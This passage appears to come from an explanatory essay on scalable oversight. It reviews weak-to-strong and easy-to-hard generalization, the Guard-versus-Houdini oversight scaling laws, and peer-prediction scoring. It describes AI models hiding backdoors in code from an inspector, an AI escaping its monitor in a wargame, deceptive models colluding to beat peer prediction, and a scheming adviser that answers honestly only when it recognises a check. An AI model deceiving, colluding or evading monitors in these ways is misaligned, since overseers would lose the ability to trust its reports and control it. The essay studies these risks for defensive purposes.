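Suppose the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student 72%, and the ceiling is 80%. The student has recovered 12 of a possible 20 points, or 60%. Later studies, such as *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), use the same measure. A student can recover a high share and still make many mistakes, as this one is wrong 28% of the time. Finding the ceiling requires right answers, so nobody could calculate the share for the question the safety team most wants to ask.

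On 22 language tasks, such as judging whether a review is favourable, students recovered more than 20% of the gap even with very weak supervisors, and the largest students often recovered more than half. On chess puzzles, students could recover more than 40% if the supervisor was not much weaker than the student, but almost nothing with the weakest supervisors. When predicting which of two ChatGPT replies people would prefer, students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap, and almost never more than 20%.

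The poor result on preferences is probably the most relevant to the safety team, because the team's question also calls for an overall judgement instead of a single best move.

Burns and colleagues raised the median share on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%, for the weakest supervisor and the strongest student, by rewarding the student for being confident in its own predictions even when they contradicted the labels. They also had a small model teach a slightly larger one, which then taught a larger one still. This helped in chess, where small gaps had been much easier to cross than large ones. It helped only slightly on language tasks and not at all on preferences, so it offers limited support for stepwise vetting.

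The students copied some of their supervisors' mistakes. On a yes-or-no task, a student that was always right would agree with its supervisor exactly as often as the supervisor was right. Suppose the supervisor is right on 70% of the questions and the student agrees with it on 80%. They can both be right on at most 70%, so they must both be wrong on at least 10%. The supervisor is wrong on 30%, so the student shares at least a third of its mistakes. In the experiments, agreement was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy. Larger students copied fewer mistakes than smaller ones, even though they had more capacity to learn them.

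Students also tended to copy more as training went on. On language tasks, stopping training at the best moment rather than at the end could raise the share recovered by 15 percentage points. But finding that moment required the answer key, which an evaluator who cannot check the answers does not have.

Burns and colleagues warned that copying the supervisor may have been harder for their students than it would be for a superhuman AI supervised by people. Their students had never had much reason to learn how small models go wrong. Future systems will have learned from enormous amounts of human writing, so they may be very good at predicting what people would say, including their mistakes. Such a student could easily become the human simulator that Christiano and colleagues worry about.

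Second, the tasks may have been unusually easy for the students, because their training text contained people's answers to similar questions. A superhuman system's most valuable knowledge would not be in any text people have written. The researchers ran a small test of this concern by having AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, supervise a model that had learned from pictures without any labels. The student still did much better than AlexNet. But people can label pictures easily, so this experiment did not involve superhuman knowledge either.

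### What the student has to know already

Later theory clarifies what weak supervision requires. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, a student's error is lower than its supervisor's by at least the amount by which the two disagree. If the supervisor's error is 10 on some scale and the disagreement is 3, the student's error is at most 7. A student that disagreed with its supervisor only where the supervisor was right would do worse than the supervisor. The assumptions exclude that case, but an evaluator without an answer key may be unable to tell whether the assumptions hold. The paper also finds that a good student needs an accurate, well-calibrated supervisor, and that too much training on weak labels does harm.

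*The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) analyses small neural networks and assumes that the strong network already has relevant knowledge from earlier training, which the weak labels bring out. If large models work the same way, weak supervision can help a system report knowledge it already has but cannot supply knowledge it lacks. The safety team would then have to ask whether its adviser has any knowledge about the safety of unprecedented models, which a good score on old studies would not show.

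Experiments on reasoning support the same conclusion. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) trained models by reinforcement (rewarding them for good answers), but with few examples, unreliable rewards, or substitute rewards that required no answer key. Whether the training carried over to new problems depended largely on the model's state before reinforcement. Some models quickly reached nearly the maximum reward, but their written reasoning did not support their answers, and they had memorised more than they had learned. Their outputs remained varied, which researchers normally take as a good sign. Training them on worked examples of reasoning before reinforcement fixed the problem, whereas more reinforcement was unlikely to.

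This gives the safety team a reason to examine how its adviser reached the 475 right answers as well as count them. If the reasoning behind many of them does not lead to the answer, the score is weak evidence of how the adviser will do on a new question. The team can check this for the old studies, whose arguments it can follow.

On an image-recognition benchmark, *Co-Supervised Learning* (2024) found that the share recovered fell steadily as the supervisor became weaker relative to the student. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) examines a student that learns from a weak model's preferences in one setting and then faces another. Its title suggests that improvement in the first setting may not carry over to the second. The safety team would be making both changes at once, moving to a more capable system and to a new kind of question. Its adviser might also gain less from human supervision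 if it shares people's mistakes, as the results of Goel and colleagues on similar models suggest.

### Right answers, but only to easy questions

In these experiments the supervisor labels everything and gets some of it wrong. Often, though, the safety team can label old studies correctly but cannot label the new one at all. In the corresponding problem, which Burns and colleagues call *easy-to-hard generalization*, developers have reliable labels for easy examples but none for hard ones, and they want to know whether a system that learns from the easy examples will be right about the hard ones.

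To study this, researchers can sort questions by difficulty, perhaps by school year or by the number of steps in a solution. They train one copy of a model on easy questions and another on hard ones, then test both on new hard questions. Suppose the model gets 40% of the hard questions right before training, 58% after training on easy ones, and 60% after training on hard ones. Training on easy questions then achieves 18 of the 20 percentage points gained by training on hard ones, or 90%. A team that cannot label hard questions could therefore get most of the benefit from easy ones, but its model would still get 42% of the hard questions wrong. The team needs to know both figures, because the 90% measures how useful the easy labels were and the 42% shows how far it can trust the answers.

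Experiments with probes gave mixed results. Training probes on simple facts was usually enough for them to work on difficult exam questions, but Poulis and colleagues found that training on short lists was not enough for longer ones. This may be because the exam questions were hard in that they asked about less familiar facts, whereas the longer lists required the model to combine more facts. If so, a probe's success on obscure facts would be poor evidence of how well it works on the safety verdict, which depends on combining hundreds of results.

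Researchers can learn more by testing several levels of difficulty than by comparing two. If an adviser is right 95% of the time at the first level, 93% at the second and 91% at the third, they might reasonably expect about 89% at a fourth. That estimate could still be badly wrong if the fourth level required a kind of reasoning that the first three did not. Even the hardest level in such a test contains only questions that somebody has answered.

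### How the chance of success falls

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how much harder oversight becomes as the overseer falls behind. They treat oversight as a contest between a Guard, which tries to catch bad behaviour, and a Houdini, which tries to get away with it. They rate the players on the Elo scale from chess, where

chance that the Guard wins = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((Houdini's rating − Guard's rating) ÷ 400))

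Players with equal ratings each win half the time. If the Guard is 400 points behind, it wins one time in 11, or about 9%.

Engels and colleagues had language models play four games. In Mafia, five villagers try to work out which other player is secretly eliminating them. In Debate, a judge chooses between two debaters. In Backdoor Code, one model hides a fault in a program and another inspects the code. In Wargames, an AI at a fictional company tries to escape from its monitor while a third model narrates the story and decides who wins. The researchers gave each model one rating as a Guard and another as a Houdini, then compared both with its general rating on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which model gives better replies.

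General ability helped one side more than the other. More capable models made better judges of debates and better monitors in Wargames, but hardly better debaters or escapees. In Backdoor Code, the hiders gained more from ability than the inspectors because more of their hidden faults worked. A working fault from a more capable model was no more likely to fool the inspector.

Engels and colleagues then calculated how well a chain of overseers would do. Each Guard oversees a somewhat stronger system, which becomes the next Guard, and the chain works only if every step succeeds. A simple version of their model shows why the number of steps matters. Suppose the final system is 800 points more capable than the first Guard, and each extra point of general ability adds one point to a player's rating in the game. Suppose also that a Guard is rated 400 points above a Houdini of the same general ability,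 because the game favours Guards.

- With one step, the Guard is effectively 400 points behind and wins 9% of the time.
- With two steps, each contest is even, and both succeed 25% of the time.
- With four steps, each succeeds 76% of the time, and all four succeed 33% of the time.
- With eight steps, each succeeds 85% of the time, but all eight succeed only 27% of the time.

Dividing the gap into more than about four steps does more harm than good, because a Guard sometimes loses even to a Houdini no more capable than itself. If the game did not favour Guards at all, a single step would be best, but it would succeed only about 1% of the time. So a chain helps only if overseers already have some advantage. One source may be that checking is easier than deceiving, though whether it is depends on the task.

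Engels and colleagues use the ratings from their games to estimate that, with the best number of steps, overseers starting 400 points behind would succeed 51.7% of the time in Debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% in Backdoor Code and 9.4% in Wargames. A judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time in Debate, so the figure for that game is close to chance. The chances of success fall further as the gap grows.

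These percentages are not forecasts for real AI companies. The researchers never ran a chain, but multiplied success rates from single contests, which assumes that failures at different steps are independent. They also extended the trends in straight lines. Their Houdinis misbehaved because the researchers prompted them to, and a model pretending to escape may be better or worse at it than one that really tries. The comparison between games is more useful. A developer could measure whether greater ability helps overseers more than the systems they oversee, and prefer methods where it does.

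### Scoring answers without an answer key

An evaluator that cannot tell good answers from bad may still be able to notice which answers help it predict other answers. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) applies this idea, called *peer prediction*, which researchers first used to get honest answers from crowds of people.

In slides about the method, Qiu and colleagues use a puzzle that asks how many times a circle of radius 1 rotates as it rolls once around the outside of a circle of radius 3. The popular answer is 3, but the right answer is 4, because going around the larger circle adds a turn. The people who set an American university entrance test in 1982 got this wrong. Someone who knows the answer is 4 can often guess that other people will say 3, but someone who believes it is 3 is unlikely to guess that anyone will say 4. A person who cannot solve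 the puzzle could therefore look for the solver who predicts the others' answers better than they predict hers.

The full method does not ask the solvers to make predictions. A weak model reads their answers and predicts for them. It first estimates how likely Bob is to give the answer he gave, then reads Alice's answer and estimates again. Alice's score is

ln(probability after reading her answer) − ln(probability before)

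Suppose Alice explains correctly why some test of a model's honesty is worthless. The weak model gives Bob's answer a probability of 20% before reading her explanation and 60% afterwards, so she scores ln 3, or about 1.1. If she had given a false explanation and the probability had fallen to 10%, she would have scored ln ½, or about −0.7. Every model takes a turn as Alice and as Bob, and the scores are summed. No one has to know at any stage whether the test is worthless.

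Qiu and colleagues tried this on about 37,000 questions from 85 fields, using an answer key only to evaluate the method. In one experiment, they trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it much less accurate, and then retrained it to prefer answers with high scores. The model recovered most of its lost accuracy, even though the model that made the predictions was about 60 times smaller than it. Training worked less well when they instead asked that small model, or even one with 7 billion parameters, to rate each answer.

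Peer prediction often worked better when the size gap between the judge and the model was larger. Ordinary AI judges did worse than guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, whereas peer prediction still worked well when the difference was more than a hundredfold. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a capable predictor hardly needs Alice to work out what Bob will say, but a weak one has to rely on her, so her honesty makes a large difference to its predictions. They found the same trend with a model that was not told to deceive but had learned to mislead people through training on human approval.

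The results were uneven, though. A predictor with 360 million parameters ranked an honest 3-billion-parameter model above a deceptive copy of it on 80% of questions. But a 3-billion-parameter predictor ranked an honest 7-billion-parameter model above its deceptive copy on only 44%, which is worse than guessing. The correlation between models' scores and their accuracy also varied by subject, from about 0.8 in mathematics and biology to almost zero in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. This is discouraging for the safety team, whose question may be less like mathematics than like a dispute among historians over evidence.

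In its basic form, the method's guarantee also requires all the participants and the predictor to start with the same beliefs about how everyone's answers are related. Each participant then does best by answering honestly as long as the others do, and no other stable pattern of behaviour would give any of them a higher reward. Qiu and colleagues prove that honesty is still approximately the best policy when starting beliefs differ, if there are enough participants and predictors, they all come from the same varied population, and their disagreements are not too extreme.

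Neither proof covers participants that lie together. In one test with four participants, the method penalised a single deceiver but rewarded deceivers when there were two or three. A smaller predictor worked better, though its results with three deceivers were mixed. A safety team whose advisers were all copies of one scheming model might start with a majority of deceivers.

Honest advisers can also mislead the team, because the method rewards them for saying what they believe, whether or not it is true. If every adviser has the same misconception, each one's mistaken answer will predict the others' answers very well. In the puzzle, the method needed somebody who knew that the answer was 4. Capable models often make the same mistakes, so the team cannot assume that any of its advisers would know the right answer.

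### Questions that nobody has answered

All these experiments, like those on debate, had an answer key, and could hardly have produced a result without one. They therefore used only questions that people had found some way to settle, which may differ from the questions people can't settle. The questions people can settle may be simpler, closer to ordinary experience, or answered in the model's training text.

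The stand-ins may also make different mistakes from people. A small model usually errs because a task is too hard for it, and its mistakes may have fairly little pattern for a larger model to learn. People also err because they share a theory, want a particular result, or want to agree with their colleagues. Burns and colleagues found early signs that students improve less on their supervisors when the supervisors' mistakes are easy to imitate, so experiments with small models could be too optimistic. They could also be too pessimistic, because a team of people can argue about a question for months, while a small model labels it instantly.

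Burns and colleagues suggest checking this by having eight-year-olds supervise a strong model and seeing whether the results look similar. The children's mistakes would at least be human, though still different from a safety team's. Adult experts would be even better supervisors, on questions that their whole profession once got wrong and has since corrected, provided the model had not read about the correction.

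A scheming adviser is a more serious problem, because it could do as well as an honest one in any experiment where it recognised that the researchers had an answer key.

The team could make checkable questions harder to recognise. It might ask the adviser 1,000 questions that the team cannot answer itself, wait for the answers, and then choose 30 at random for outside specialists to investigate for several weeks each. The adviser could not know in advance which answers would be checked. If it had answered 10% of the 1,000 falsely, there would be a 96% chance of at least one false answer among the 30. The team could then learn how the adviser answers any question that specialists could settle with enough time and money, but the adviser might still recognise a question that is beyond the specialists too.

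Researchers could also train a model to answer falsely on some questions that the evaluator cannot check, as Cooney and colleagues did with their 13 liars, and then test which oversight methods detect the false answers. Only the researchers would have the answer key. A method that failed this test would be hard to defend, but passing would show only that it worked against a deceiver that people had designed.

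The most direct evidence would come from questions that were open when the adviser answered them and were settled later. The team could ask it hundreds of questions about experiments nobody has run or conjectures nobody has proved or refuted, and store the answers where nobody can change them. Suppose that five years later people have settled 300 of the questions, and the adviser was right about 280 of them, or 93%. It was right on 95% of the old studies, so its accuracy would have been almost as high on open questions. If it had been right about only 210, or 70%, the team would know that its record on old studies overstated its accuracy on open questions.

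Such a test is slow, and the team would probably be using a different adviser by the time the results arrived. Supporters of stepwise vetting suggest removing recent research from a model's training data. This would give quicker results, but researchers would be testing a model they had built for the purpose instead of the adviser itself.

Some kinds of question are also more likely than others to be settled eventually. People will eventually run an experiment or find a proof, but they may never agree about a moral question. The adviser's verdict that the new model is safe is easier to refute than to confirm. Serious harm would show that the verdict was wrong, but five years without any could mean either that it was right or that the model has not yet been in the circumstances in which it would do harm.
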